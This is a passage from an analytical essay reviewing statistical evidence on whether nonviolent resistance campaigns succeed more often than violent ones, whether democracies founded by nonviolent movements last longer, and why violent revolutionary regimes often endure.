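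That is less damaging than it sounds, because the model was already close to the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.07, and one extra campaign out of 135 can hardly change the size of the estimated advantage. In a more informative test, Dworschak drew 10,000 new samples of 134 campaigns from the original ones, allowing repeats, to see how much the estimate depended on particular cases. The estimated effect of nonviolence was positive in 93% of the samples but significant at the 5% level in only 16%. When he made failed nonviolent campaigns twice as likely to enter the sample, the estimates centred almost exactly on zero.

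These models may also understate the effect of nonviolence. Unarmed methods are supposed to work largely by attracting more people, so comparing only campaigns of the same size hides part of their benefit, just as comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would hide much of the harm of smoking. Dworschak reran the models without the number of participants. The table shows the estimated advantage from a simplified version of each model and the number of added failures that the original version usually withstood.

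| Controls for continent and decade? | Controls for number of participants? | Estimated advantage in success rate | Added failures the result usually withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 percentage points | None |
| No | No | 34 percentage points | Up to 17 |
| Yes | Yes | 12 percentage points | Not significant to begin with |
| Yes | No | 26 percentage points | Up to 7 |

Leaving out the number of participants creates the opposite problem. A cause that is already popular may draw large crowds and also make it easier for a campaign to stay peaceful, so the estimated effect of nonviolence would include the effects of popularity. Dworschak estimated how strong such a hidden factor would need to be to change the results. A factor as closely related to method and success as the campaign's goal is would make both of the larger estimates statistically insignificant, although the 34-point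 estimate would miss the threshold only narrowly.

### Campaigns that mix methods

The original dataset counts a campaign of strikes and boycotts as nonviolent even if some participants threw stones. In *Debunking the myths behind nonviolent civil resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin argued that two categories are too few. He used four: nonviolent campaigns; campaigns with unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, stone-throwing or arson by civilians without firearms; campaigns with "reactive" violence, in which protesters fought back against the state; and fully violent campaigns. Under this classification, nonviolent campaigns did less well than the book had reported, and campaigns with unarmed or reactive violence did better.

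Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that Anisin does not make clear how much violence moves a campaign out of the nonviolent category. He lists the 1991–93 campaign in Madagascar under unarmed violence, but news reports mention rock-throwing at only 2% of its 147 recorded events. He puts the 1986 movement against Marcos in the Philippines in the same category, although some people had Molotov cocktails and homemade grenades, which one could reasonably call arms. Anisin also classified the campaigns himself, while Chenoweth and Stephan had outside experts review their classifications.

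Onken and colleagues also suggest that the size of a movement could explain his result. A large movement is more likely to win, to include some people who throw stones, and to have journalists report it when they do. Violence would then accompany success without causing it. But the same reasoning applies to the original finding about nonviolence.

Anisin's recoding shows that some of the campaigns counted in the 53% figure included riots or fighting with police, so the figure is not a success rate for strictly nonviolent campaigns.

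Anisin also added nineteenth-century campaigns. He found no nonviolent ones and many violent ones, most of which had succeeded, so the overall success rate for violence rose. Onken and colleagues point out that he left out Hungary's largely nonviolent struggle for autonomy from Austria, which inspired Gandhi. They add that nineteenth-century rebels could often get rifles comparable to the government's, whereas later rebels faced machine guns, tanks and aircraft. This difference in weapons is a good reason not to judge armed revolt today by its nineteenth-century record. It also implies that the advantage of nonviolence depends partly on military technology, and so may not follow from any general connection between means and ends.

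### Choosing nonviolence where winning is easier

Even if the data are complete and correctly classified, nonviolent campaigns might win more often because of which movements choose nonviolence. In a 2021 paper, Marianne Dahl and three co-authors argued that movements with wide potential support tend to choose nonviolent methods because numbers are their main strength, while movements that cannot attract a crowd are more likely to take up arms. If so, an armed group with few supporters would gain little by switching to strikes and marches. *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* similarly points out that nonviolent movements may attract more people because they are concentrated in cities or make different demands, rather than because they are nonviolent.

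*Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes Chenoweth's answer that activists know too little to match their methods to their prospects. They cannot tell whether a government will ignore them or start shooting. They also disagree about what works, so some people in a campaign choose nonviolence while others in the same circumstances choose violence. This is a good reply to the idea that movements pick a method by calculating their odds, but a selection effect does not require calculation. A popular movement may stay peaceful because it never becomes desperate, and its popularity may also help it win.

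The book also tried to address selection with instrumental variables, which must affect success only through the choice of method. Its instruments included the country's democracy score and an index of its national power. Dworschak points out that the main models control for both measures, on the assumption that they may affect success directly. A powerful state can defeat a campaign whatever methods the campaign uses, so these instruments cannot isolate the effect of nonviolence. Dworschak reproduced the instrumental estimates, and correcting a technical error in them did not change their conclusion, but neither result makes the instruments valid.

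### The dispute in 2026

Crabtree and Holbein combine several of these criticisms in a paper dated April 2026. Their most serious charge is that some of the book's results "were misreported in ways that make the data appear to support civil resistance". The asterisks that Dworschak found fit this description. But Dworschak attributed them to how the book's authors chose to mark a joint test, and a footnote in the book disclosed that choice, so the asterisks are not evidence of an attempt to deceive.

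Crabtree and Holbein also report that the advantage of nonviolence does not hold up under modest, reasonable changes to the models and is sensitive to factors the models leave out. They consider the assumptions behind the instrumental variables implausible and the resulting estimates unstable. Such estimates are often unstable when an instrument has little influence on the choice of method. If the radio broadcasts in the earlier example had raised the share of nonviolent campaigns by 2 percentage points instead of 20, mismeasuring that rise as 1 point would have doubled the estimated effect of nonviolence.

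They dispute the claim of a "strong, unconditional advantage", but write that their result is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Another version of the paper, *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree, 2026), has "fails" instead of "backfires" in the same sentence. Under either wording, nonviolence may still have an advantage that the cross-national data are too weak to establish.

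Chenoweth and Stephan have corrected the book without giving up its conclusion. In April 2026 they posted a new erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, which replaced a list of errors from 2019. The web page with these corrections still describes nonviolent campaigns as more than twice as effective as violent ones. In *Data Projects*, Chenoweth also lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The title seems to be a direct reply to Crabtree and Holbein, who had subtitled their paper "Not Very".

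The evidence looks much stronger in some comparisons than in others. The gap in raw success rates is large, and many failed nonviolent campaigns would have to be missing from the data to explain it away. The estimate from the fullest model is much smaller and very uncertain, but that model drops more than half of the campaigns and controls for the number of participants, which nonviolence is supposed to increase. Better controls cannot fully resolve this, because a cause's popularity before the campaign is hard to measure and could affect both the choice of method and the result.

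### Which groups benefit?

An average advantage could also hide large differences between groups. Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts examined this in a 2022 paper. They combined a later version of Chenoweth's data with a dataset on ethnic barriers to civil resistance, and compared campaigns by dominant ethnic groups with campaigns by minorities or groups excluded from power. According to Ratner, in *The Limits of Non-Violence*, nonviolent movements from dominant groups were roughly 20% more likely to succeed than violent ones, but nonviolence had no advantage for minorities.

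Manekin and Mitts suspected that onlookers see minority protesters as violent however they behave. To test this, they showed people in the United States and Israel news reports of protests in which only the protesters' ethnicity varied. American respondents rated a peaceful street march as 8.5% more violent when the marchers were Black, and were 75% more likely to remember them doing something violent. Israeli respondents rated peaceful marches by Ethiopian Jews as 11% more violent than marches by white Jews, and peaceful marches by Arabs as 16% more violent. Telling respondents that the protesters had publicly committed to nonviolence made little difference.

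When the reports described violence, such as protesters destroying police cars, the differences between groups mostly disappeared. So minorities seem to get less credit for being peaceful, rather than being judged more harshly for everything they do. This would make nonviolence less effective at winning over bystanders. But a survey measures how people react to a news report, so it is an inference that this bias causes whole campaigns to fail.

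The study's statistical results are less secure. Dollbaum, Dollbaum and Borbáth (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, reran the analyses with a series of changes. They confirmed the general direction of the effects in both the campaign data and the experiments, but the effects' size and statistical significance did not hold up under some of the changes. Minority campaigns are a small part of an already small dataset, so it is not surprising that their results change with the analysis.

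*Resistance is Not Futile* (2026), an article in the Journal of Peace Research, challenges the most pessimistic conclusion by reporting that excluded groups did better with nonviolent methods than with violent ones. It uses new data that track how a campaign's ethnic make-up changes over time, because a protest may begin within one minority and later become a coalition. In line with Manekin and Mitts, campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up only of privileged ones.

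Nonviolence can work less well for excluded groups than for privileged ones and still be the better option for excluded groups. In an invented example, nonviolent campaigns succeed 50% of the time for privileged groups and 30% for excluded groups, while violent campaigns by excluded groups succeed 15% of the time. A movement deciding what to do needs to know whether nonviolence or violence is more likely to succeed for a group like its own, and the two studies disagree about that.

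### What can still be claimed about winning

It remains true that, among the campaigns researchers have recorded and classified by their main method, nonviolent ones have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. The evidence does not support the conclusion that a typical armed movement would double its chances by putting down its weapons, or that a small or despised minority can expect the same success as a movement that most of the country supports.

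These criticisms do little to support armed struggle either. Anisin's results favour protests with some rioting or self-defence, which is very different from guerrilla war. Dworschak writes that his findings suggest, at most, that violent and nonviolent methods are equally effective. This matters for the dispute between Gandhi and Trotsky, because people who defend violence as a regrettable necessity usually assume that peaceful methods are less likely to win. The cross-national data do not support that assumption in general, although it may be right in particular cases.

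If violent and nonviolent campaigns were equally likely to win, the harm each causes would matter more in choosing between them. Onken and colleagues point to Algeria's war of independence from France, which the dataset records as a successful violent campaign. The war killed hundreds of thousands of people, and by some accounts a million or more, in a country of nine million.

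## Do democracies won by nonviolent movements last longer?

Peaceful and armed movements could leave different kinds of government behind even if they won equally often. Gandhi, Goldman and the Jura anarchists cared about this more than about winning, because they expected a movement that relied on domination to reproduce it in whatever it built. Researchers have tested the idea by following new democracies over time and comparing those that came out of unarmed mass movements with the others.

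Most of these studies follow a country only after it becomes a democracy, so they exclude peaceful uprisings that only replace one dictator with another and armed revolutions that set up durable dictatorships. They measure how long democracy lasts once it has begun, but not how likely a peaceful victory is to produce a lasting democracy.

### How long new democracies survive

*The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* (Bayer, Bethke and Lambach, 2016) studied 112 democracies that began between 1955 and 2006. Democracies that had a nonviolent campaign during their transition faced less than half the hazard of breakdown of those that did not. The paper also used propensity score matching, which compares countries that had such a campaign with countries that seemed about equally likely to have one but did not. Median survival was 47 years after nonviolent resistance and 5 years after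 violent resistance.

The figure of 47 years is easy to misread because the data span only 51 years. Researchers could follow a democracy for 47 years only if it began before 1960. Many nonviolent transitions came around 1989 or later, and those democracies were at most 17 years old when the data ended.

The standard way to estimate a median from unfinished cases is to lower the estimated share of survivors each time a democracy breaks down, by the fraction that country makes up of the democracies still under observation at that age. Suppose the estimate is 60% after 40 years, and only four democracies are old enough to follow further. If one of them breaks down in its 47th year, the estimate falls by a quarter, to 45%, and the median becomes 47 years. If that country had remained a democracy, there would be no median to report. Such a median is good evidence that most of these democracies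 survived for as long as they were observed, but very weak evidence of how long a democracy founded in 1990 will last.

The median of five years after violent resistance has a different weakness, in that it may come from very few cases. *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy* (Bethke and Pinckney, 2019) covers a similar set of 101 democracies that began between 1945 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns brought about 41 of them and violent campaigns only four. The other 56 began without a resistance campaign, usually because the old elite opened up the system. If the earlier study had a similarly small violent group, its median depends on how long democracy lasted in two or three countries.

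The halved hazard is a better summary than the two medians. If the hazard is steady, a median of 47 years means that about 1.5% of democracies break down each year, and a median of 5 years means about 13%, a ninefold difference. The halved hazard shows a smaller difference because it compares nonviolent transitions with all others, most of which were led by elites rather than guerrillas.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. Dahl and colleagues found that mass mobilisation was associated with transitions to democracy mainly between the early 1980s and about 2010, when foreign governments and lenders were unusually supportive of democracy. New democracies of that period may have survived because of this support, however they came about.

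### The length of the campaign

Mohammad Ali Kadivar reached a more specific conclusion in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018). He was responding to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1984 that mass movements had seldom, if ever, founded lasting democracies. Kadivar followed 112 democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. (Both studies happen to have 112 cases.) Democracies that followed long unarmed campaigns were the least likely to break down, but whether unarmed mobilisation had occurred at all did not predict survival.

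In the usual model of this kind, each additional year of mobilisation multiplies the hazard of democratic breakdown by the same factor, so small yearly effects compound. If, hypothetically, each year cut the hazard by a fifth, a democracy that followed a one-year campaign would face 80% of the hazard of one that arose without mobilisation. The figure would be 51% after a three-year campaign and 26% after a six-year campaign.

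The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Bayer and colleagues asked whether a campaign was present, which gives a six-week uprising the same weight as a ten-year struggle. If only long campaigns help, the average effect of a campaign depends on how many long ones are in the data. Bethke and Pinckney's data include only campaigns that held at least two mass events within a year. This excludes some brief, unorganised protests, so the presence of a campaign may partly reflect organisation. The studies also cover different years and use different lists of democracies. With so few breakdowns to analyse, a handful of changes to the data can decide whether a result is statistically significant.

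A campaign's length is also an imperfect measure of its organising. A movement that lasts six years under a dictatorship probably had strong unions, churches or student groups to begin with, and these might have protected the later democracy even if the dictator had fallen in a month. Short campaigns can lead to lasting democracies too. The Velvet Revolution in Czechoslovakia took about six weeks in 1989, and the Czech Republic is still a democracy, though it had the advantages of a fairly rich economy and the prospect of joining the European Union.

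### South Africa

Kadivar used South Africa to examine how a long campaign might protect a democracy. He argued that keeping an unarmed uprising going for years forces people to build organisations, which later supply the new regime with leaders, connect the government to society, and limit what the government can do.

South Africa in the 1980s and 1990s offers examples of all three. The United Democratic Front, launched in 1983, joined hundreds of local associations, churches, student groups and unions against apartheid, and a national union federation, COSATU, followed in 1985. Thousands of people learned to chair meetings, negotiate and answer to members by running rent boycotts and strikes under a state of emergency. One of them was Cyril Ramaphosa, who led the mineworkers' union and later chaired the assembly that wrote the democratic constitution. COSATU became a formal ally of the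 African National Congress (ANC), which gave organised workers a way to influence the governing party. When President Thabo Mbeki's government refused to provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, the Treatment Action Campaign, whose founders included former anti-apartheid activists, organised marches and took the government to court, winning in 2002.

The ANC also had an armed wing. *Online Appendix for "Critical Junctures"* (Wantchékon and García-Ponce, 2014), a set of short histories of African independence movements, traces it to the Sharpeville massacre of 1960, when police killed 67 unarmed protesters. The ANC set up the armed wing the next year under Nelson Mandela, to force the government to negotiate by attacking white-owned property while avoiding harm to people. Kadivar treats South Africa as a case of sustained unarmed uprising, which makes the armed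 struggle secondary to the mass movement. This is a reasonable account of what put the most pressure on the government, since the guerrillas never came close to defeating the army. But township residents also killed suspected informers, and fighting between supporters of the ANC and the rival Inkatha movement killed thousands of people before the 1994 election. The case is therefore much better evidence for the value of organising than for that of nonviolence.

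South Africa also shows that a democracy can count as surviving even if power has not yet passed from one party to another. The ANC has led every national government since 1994. It lost its majority in 2024 but kept the presidency by forming a coalition.

Political scientists often treat two such peaceful handovers as a sign that a democracy is secure, because by then both the old opposition and the old government have accepted defeat. Bethke applied this test in 2017 and found that a nonviolent transition did not clearly make a first peaceful handover more likely. But among democracies that had already had one, those with nonviolent origins were substantially more likely to have a second. This second finding is weaker than it seems because it comes from a smaller, more successful group of countries. The first finding fits South Africa well, because a movement that most of the country credits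 with its liberation can keep winning elections for decades.

### Which parts of democracy improve

Bethke and Pinckney studied what sort of democracy follows nonviolent movements. They used an index from 0 to 1 that combines elected officials, free and fair elections, freedom of expression, freedom of association and the right to vote. Because only four of their 101 democracies followed violent campaigns, they grouped these with the elite-led transitions. Their results therefore mainly compare mass movements with reform from above.

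They combined matching with difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. A year before the transition, both groups of countries scored about 0.32. A year after it, countries with nonviolent campaigns averaged 0.65 and the others 0.51, so the first group gained 0.14 more. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed advantage, such as a long-standing democratic culture, because a fixed advantage would raise a country's score both before and after. Matching makes the groups similar in income, urbanisation, past instability, previous military rule and the number of democratic neighbours.

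The table shows how much more the countries with nonviolent campaigns improved, over periods of one to five years after the transition.

| Component | Extra improvement | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.14 to 0.20 | Significant in every period |
| Freedom of association | 0.17 to 0.22 | Significant in every period |
| Freedom of expression | 0.19 to 0.21 | Significant in every period |
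| Free and fair elections | Positive | Significant only three or four years after, and sensitive to the data used |
| Elected officials | Slightly negative | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Right to vote | About zero | Indistinguishable from zero |

A difference of 0.2 is roughly the gap between the United States and Nepal in 2017. The lack of any effect on elected officials and voting rights is unsurprising, since a country needed both to count as a democracy. The weak effect on elections is more surprising, because rigged elections have started many nonviolent uprisings, yet the democracies that followed did not reliably run better elections than democracies that elites had introduced.

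The pattern fits the idea that people go on demanding the freedoms they used in the campaign. Bethke and Pinckney give the example of Benin, where civil society groups helped write the constitution after a peaceful transition in 1991 and protested in 2006 and 2016 against attempts to give the president a third term. In Poland, after days of street protests in 2017, President Andrzej Duda vetoed a law that threatened the courts' independence. But Duda signed revised versions of the court reforms that December, and in 2019 Benin held a parliamentary election without any opposition parties. The statistical data end too early to include such setbacks.

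Bethke and Pinckney also argue that deals between elites tend to suppress discussion of past abuses. They contrast Spain's informal "Pact of Forgetting" with South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. But South Africa's transition was also a negotiated deal, and the commission could grant amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes, which weakens the contrast.

Difference-in-differences cannot account for advantages that were growing during the campaign. If a dictatorship had begun to loosen its control of newspapers and unions, that could have encouraged both the protests and the later freedoms. Bethke and Pinckney acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they report that nonviolent campaigns tended to arise in settings more hostile to democracy than average. One would expect the opposite if movements succeeded only where democracy was already developing.

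What people do after the old ruler falls also seems to matter. Pinckney treated the transition as a period with its own challenges in *When Civil Resistance Succeeds* (2018), and developed the argument in his 2020 book, *From Dissent to Democracy*. He argues that democracy is most likely when citizens stay mobilised throughout the transition, so that new leaders cannot quietly keep the old system, and also move their disputes from the streets into parties, elections and courts. Egyptians stayed mobilised but did not move their disputes into these institutions. In June 2013, huge crowds demanded the removal of the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and the army used the protests to justify taking power. The skills that bring down a dictator can also bring down an elected government, so a habit of protest helps democracy only if people also accept political defeat.

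### Protest and insurgency in African independence movements

Studies of new democracies follow a country for a few years or decades after its transition. Wantchékon and García-Ponce (2014) looked for a much longer legacy in *Critical Junctures*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2023. They classified African countries by how they had fought colonial rule and compared how democratic they were after 1990, often more than 30 years after independence.

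A country counted as having a legacy of rural insurgency if, between 1900 and independence, it had an anti-colonial revolt that began in a rural or outlying area, sought independence or a change of regime, used guerrilla tactics and caused at least 1,000 deaths. About 43% of the independence movements met this definition, and all other countries counted as cases of urban protest. After 1990, the insurgency countries scored about 0.2 lower than the urban protest countries on a democracy scale from 0 to 1, or 4 points lower on the Polity scale from -10 to 10. The gap remained after adjustments for geography, colonial history, income, population and ethnic and religious divisions.

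In its historical background, *Critical Junctures* presents Nyerere as a model of the peaceful strategy. In 1958 he told his party, "We shall be as clean in our methods as we are in our aims." This was a direct statement of means-ends consistency, yet within seven years Tanzania was a one-party state. The published version of the paper reports a statistically significant link between the type of movement and democracy only for the period after the Cold War. Wantchékon and García-Ponce argue that the superpowers had propped up governments of all kinds, so the influence of local political traditions could emerge only after the Soviet Union collapsed. If they are right, peaceful methods did not protect democracy in the first decades after independence but made it easier to build later.

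#### Is mountainous terrain a good instrument?

Colonies with armed independence movements may have differed from the rest in ways that also harmed democracy. Wantchékon and García-Ponce therefore used the share of a country covered by mountains as an instrumental variable, because mountains help guerrillas hide. In their data, mountainous countries were more likely to have had rural insurgencies. The method also requires that mountains affect democracy today only through the type of independence movement, which is a harder condition to meet.

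There is good reason to doubt this, because mountains make it expensive to build roads, collect taxes and run elections, and they shelter rebels after independence as well as before it. The two researchers report that mountainous terrain was not associated with later income, violent conflict, or ethnic and religious divisions, but with only about 49 countries, they could easily have missed a real effect. They also found that their estimate stayed significant even when they assumed that mountains directly do a lot of damage to democracy. This is a useful check, though nobody knows how much direct damage is realistic.

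They argue that insurgencies created lasting habits of violent politics. If they are right and mountains led to insurgency, mountainous countries should have had more violence after independence. The finding that these countries did not helps to defend the instrument but counts against the explanation. Both could still hold if "violent conflict" means civil war and the habits show up in smaller ways, such as riots and political killings.

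The short histories in the online appendix raise two other problems. First, "urban protest" includes countries with hardly any protest. According to the appendix, Botswana became independent "without generating a significant African nationalist movement", and Mauritius followed "more of a natural progression than a true independence movement". Both have been among Africa's most stable democracies, but this may be because they avoided a bitter struggle, not because of anything people learned from marching. Second, because the starting date is 1900, Tanganyika's Maji Maji revolt of 1905 to 1907, in which perhaps 75,000 rebels died, seems to meet the conditions for a rural insurgency, even though it happened under German rule and half a century before Nyerere's campaign.

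The other problem is that many armed movements started out peaceful. In Cameroon, the main independence party stayed largely peaceful until 1956, the year after France banned it. The ANC took up arms after the Sharpeville massacre. A colonial government that shoots protesters may push a movement towards violence and also leave behind a brutal police force. Some of the 0.2 gap therefore probably reflects the rulers' methods rather than the movements'.

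A test in the appendix makes the result more convincing. It also adjusts for how centralised societies were before colonisation, using the 40 countries with data, and insurgency countries still scored 0.12 to 0.29 lower, depending on the measure and the other adjustments. The nine countries dropped for lack of data included Cape Verde and Mauritius, so a few successful island democracies cannot explain the gap.

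#### Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde

Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde come close to a natural experiment, because a single party, the PAIGC, led both Portuguese colonies to independence. The party began with peaceful demands, but decided it would have to fight after Portuguese forces killed about 50 protesting dockworkers in 1959. Nearly all the fighting took place in the jungles and swamps of Guinea-Bissau rather than on the islands of Cape Verde.

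The later histories of Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde differ as the theory predicts. Guinea-Bissau had a coup in 1980, a civil war in the late 1990s and then several more coups. Cape Verde was also a one-party state at first, but the ruling party lost free elections in 1991 and stepped down. Power has since changed hands peacefully more than once.

Cape Verde and Guinea-Bissau, however, are a poor illustration of the role of terrain. The working paper attributes the party's peaceful strategy in Cape Verde to "flat terrain", but several of the islands are steep and volcanic, while Guinea-Bissau is mostly low-lying. The party's founder, Amílcar Cabral, wrote that his movement had to turn the people into the mountain it needed. Whatever its terrain, a small archipelago is a bad place for a guerrilla war because a navy can cut it off.

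The case also complicates the argument about habits. Cape Verde's first president had been the secretary general of the PAIGC, and its first prime minister, Pedro Pires, had been a military commander. Both accepted defeat in 1991, which is evidence against the idea that leading an armed struggle makes people unable to give up power. Cape Verde had no army or population that had lived through a war on its own soil. This suggests that any damage came less from the leaders' commitment to violence than from the war's effects on the country. But the two countries also differ in education, ethnic divisions and emigration, so this comparison alone cannot settle the matter.

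#### Evidence that habits persist

Wantchékon and García-Ponce looked at how people protested after independence to show that political behaviour links the independence movements to later democracy. Countries with a history of urban protest later had more demonstrations and strikes, while countries that had rural insurgencies had more violent collective action and repressive government. Goldman's theory of habit predicts this pattern, which is some of the best evidence for the theory.

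It doesn't show that habit is responsible, though. A union that organised a strike in 1955 may have organised another in 1995 because it still had offices, members and a strike fund. The hills that sheltered rebels in the 1950s were also still there in the 1990s. To isolate habit, researchers would need to find people who grew up around peaceful protest but no longer had the organisations behind it, and see whether they still behaved differently.

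### Principle, organisation or a broad coalition?

Nonviolent movements may leave stronger democracies for at least three reasons. People who reject violence on principle may go on treating opponents decently once they are in power. Unarmed campaigns may need a lot of organisation, which remains useful afterwards. Or they may bring together so many different groups that none can rule alone.

The evidence that a principled commitment to nonviolence makes democracies last longer is the weakest. Most participants in the campaigns studied were not committed to nonviolence on ethical grounds, and none of these studies measures whether more principled movements left better democracies than tactical ones. Kadivar's result also counts against this explanation, because a principled commitment should matter in a short campaign as well as in a long one. However, Bethke and Pinckney suggest that nonviolent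 movements attract people who already favour inclusion and compromise. If so, participants held these values before the movement adopted nonviolence, and a movement without such people would gain less from adopting it.

There is more support for organisation as the explanation. It explains why longer campaigns are followed by more durable democracies, and why the gains are concentrated in freedom of association and expression, which unions, churches and newspapers have the strongest interest in defending. The kind of organisation must also matter, because armed movements are organised too, yet long guerrilla wars in Africa mostly have not produced lasting democracies. A federation of local associations can survive its leaders' victory and oppose them, whereas a guerrilla army usually becomes the new government's army. The Jura anarchists made a similar argument in 1871, although they were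 objecting to central command, not violence.

A broad coalition is harder to separate from organisation, because building one takes a lot of organising. Bethke and Pinckney note that scholars often credit large and diverse campaigns with keeping new rulers in check, but that nobody had tested this systematically. *How Civil Resistance Improves Inclusive Democracy* argues that research has concentrated on formal institutions. It uses Uruguay, which had a resistance campaign from below, to suggest that such campaigns also affect how inclusive a new democracy is in practice.

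A broad movement can also include allies who later threaten democracy. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, which examines 36 successful revolts since 1945, argues that democracy becomes less likely as the army's part in a revolt grows. In the Philippines, officers who had helped to remove Marcos later tried several times to overthrow the elected government that replaced him. Violent movements can also be broad. *Critical Junctures and Political Development* (2025) examines five southern African countries whose liberation struggles were violent and based on mass mobilisation. Cases like these are the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because they combine violence with wide participation, but there are too few for a statistical comparison.

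The evidence tentatively suggests that independent organisation, rather than principle, matters most to whether a democracy lasts. If that is right, renouncing violence is not enough, and a peaceful movement that depends on one leader or a few weeks of huge demonstrations has little reason to expect a durable democracy. It would do better to build unions and local associations that can later stand up to its own leaders.

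## Can violent revolutions also produce lasting results?

Some violent revolutions have set up dictatorships that lasted longer than most democracies. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years, and Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted 85. The regimes in China, Vietnam and Cuba are still in power. These cases are evidence against the view that domination cannot build anything durable.

### Twenty revolutionary regimes

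In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) count 20 revolutionary autocracies since 1900. They estimate that 71% lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of other autocracies. These figures are equivalent to constant annual risks of collapse of about 1.1% and 5.4%, respectively. The gap remains after adjustments for economic development, growth, oil wealth and type of autocracy.

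They define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime by a mass movement from outside the state, in which the old state collapses and the new rulers rapidly transform society. They started with a list of 355 autocracies and kept those whose rulers came from outside the state, seized power irregularly and tried to bring about radical change. This excluded any revolution that founded a democracy, so the 71% measures how long revolutionary dictatorships last, not how often violent revolutions lead to dictatorship.

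The list also omits regimes that collapsed before the end of their first calendar year. To find revolutionary governments they had missed, Levitsky and Way checked 219 autocratic leaders who held power for less than a year. They found two, in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, and included them in the 20. But the 71% figure does not seem to include them. Using the chapter's dates for the other 18 regimes gives almost exactly 71%, and adding Finland and Hungary lowers it to about 64%. Adding the other governments that collapsed in their first year would lower the 19% too.

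The data may still omit some governments that fell within weeks, because they may never have started the radical measures that would qualify them as revolutionary. The data also omit insurgencies that never took power, so 71% is not an insurgency's chance of lasting success.

### How war strengthens a new regime

Most revolutionary governments start out weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's major cities, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba without a party until 1965. Levitsky and Way argue that, despite this weakness, ideology leads many revolutionaries to confiscate property, attack religious institutions or try to spread revolution abroad, which provokes armed enemies at home and abroad. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war.

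War destroyed some of these regimes. The Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam into invading Cambodia, and the Taliban lost power in 2001 after refusing to break with al-Qaeda. In regimes that survive, Levitsky and Way argue, war has three effects:

- **A united elite.** When a regime's survival is at stake, its leaders treat dissent as treason. After Lenin fell ill, Trotsky pledged loyalty to a leadership that included Stalin, whom he despised, when an open challenge might have succeeded.
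- **A loyal army and police.** The revolutionaries build new forces from their own fighters, so commanders and politicians are often the same people. Stalin purged 90% of his top officers in 1937 and 1938 without a revolt by the army. The military overthrew only two of the 20 regimes.
- **No organised rivals.** War gives rulers a reason and the means to destroy independent groups. During Russia's civil war the Bolsheviks eliminated the other socialist parties as well as the landowners.

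Regimes that moderated their programmes to avoid such conflicts were weaker. Bolivia's revolutionary government fell to a coup after 12 years, and Guinea-Bissau's fell to a military rebellion after 25. Wantchékon and García-Ponce would trace Guinea-Bissau's troubles to its guerrilla war, but Levitsky and Way blame its leaders for being too cautious after the war to build a strong state.

This theory agrees with Goldman that the methods of the struggle carry over into the new state, as a political army, a large secret police and a habit of treating opponents as traitors. But it contradicts the hope that such a state will be fragile. Even if Gandhi was right that gains won by threat last only as long as the threat, a regime with informers in every apartment block can keep up the threat for decades.

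#### How convincing is the explanation?

Revolutions usually happen where a state has already collapsed, which should make the next regime less stable. This makes it harder to argue that favourable conditions caused both the revolution and the regime's long life. But Levitsky and Way's measures of their three effects are partly circular. They call an elite cohesive if few leaders defect, and an army loyal if it rarely attempts a coup. A regime without defections or coups has already avoided two of the main ways autocracies fall.

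According to a scholarly review of the book *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), only six of the 20 regimes had all three features. Five of the six were communist, and many scholars consider the sixth, Angola, communist too. Mexico and Iran lasted for decades without all three. The book also excludes 13 regimes as foreign-controlled, including six communist governments in Eastern Europe that did not come from revolutions. Most of these governments had the same three features, which suggests that communist organisation may produce them without a revolutionary war. However, the Eastern European governments fell around 1989, while those in China, Cuba and Vietnam outlived the Soviet Union.

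Events in Iran severely tested the theory in 2026. After mass protests in January, American and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. Vatanka (2026, *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime*) describes how the regime quickly promoted his son Mojtaba and how the Revolutionary Guards, a force created by the revolution, tightened their hold on power. Hafezi and McDowall (2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*) reported in July that the new leader had still not appeared in public, but the Islamic Republic remained in power.

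### Why unarmed revolutions are easier to reverse

If war builds strong states, movements that win without fighting may be more vulnerable to their old rulers. Killian Clarke, a political scientist at Georgetown University, collected the first worldwide data on this question. His *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* (2023) examines 123 revolutions between 1900 and 2015. It defines revolution more broadly than Levitsky and Way do, counting any mass movement, armed or unarmed, that overthrew a regime. It defines counterrevolution as a coup, invasion, rebellion or uprising within ten years that involved the old regime's former officials and aimed to restore a version of that regime.

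Old rulers tried to return after 65 of the revolutions and succeeded after 22, or 18% of all the revolutions. Seventeen of those 22 counterrevolutions overthrew governments that had no army or militia of their own. Counterrevolutions toppled 28% of the governments without their own forces and 8% of those with them.

Clarke found no significant link between violence and whether the old regime attempted a comeback. He suggests that violent revolutions leave former rulers more desperate but less well armed, and that these effects may cancel out. But counterrevolutions were less likely to succeed after deadlier revolutions, with about a 50% chance of success after the least deadly and about 10% after the deadliest.

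In the 2025 Democracy Paradox interview *Killian Clarke Warns Counterrevolution is a Threat to Nascent Democracies*, Clarke divided revolutions by aim instead of method. Counterrevolutions reversed about 30% of democratic revolutions but less than 10% of leftist and ethnonationalist ones. His short explanation is that democratic revolutionaries "don't have guns". They also tend to form broad coalitions, which help bring down a ruler but often split once they have to govern.

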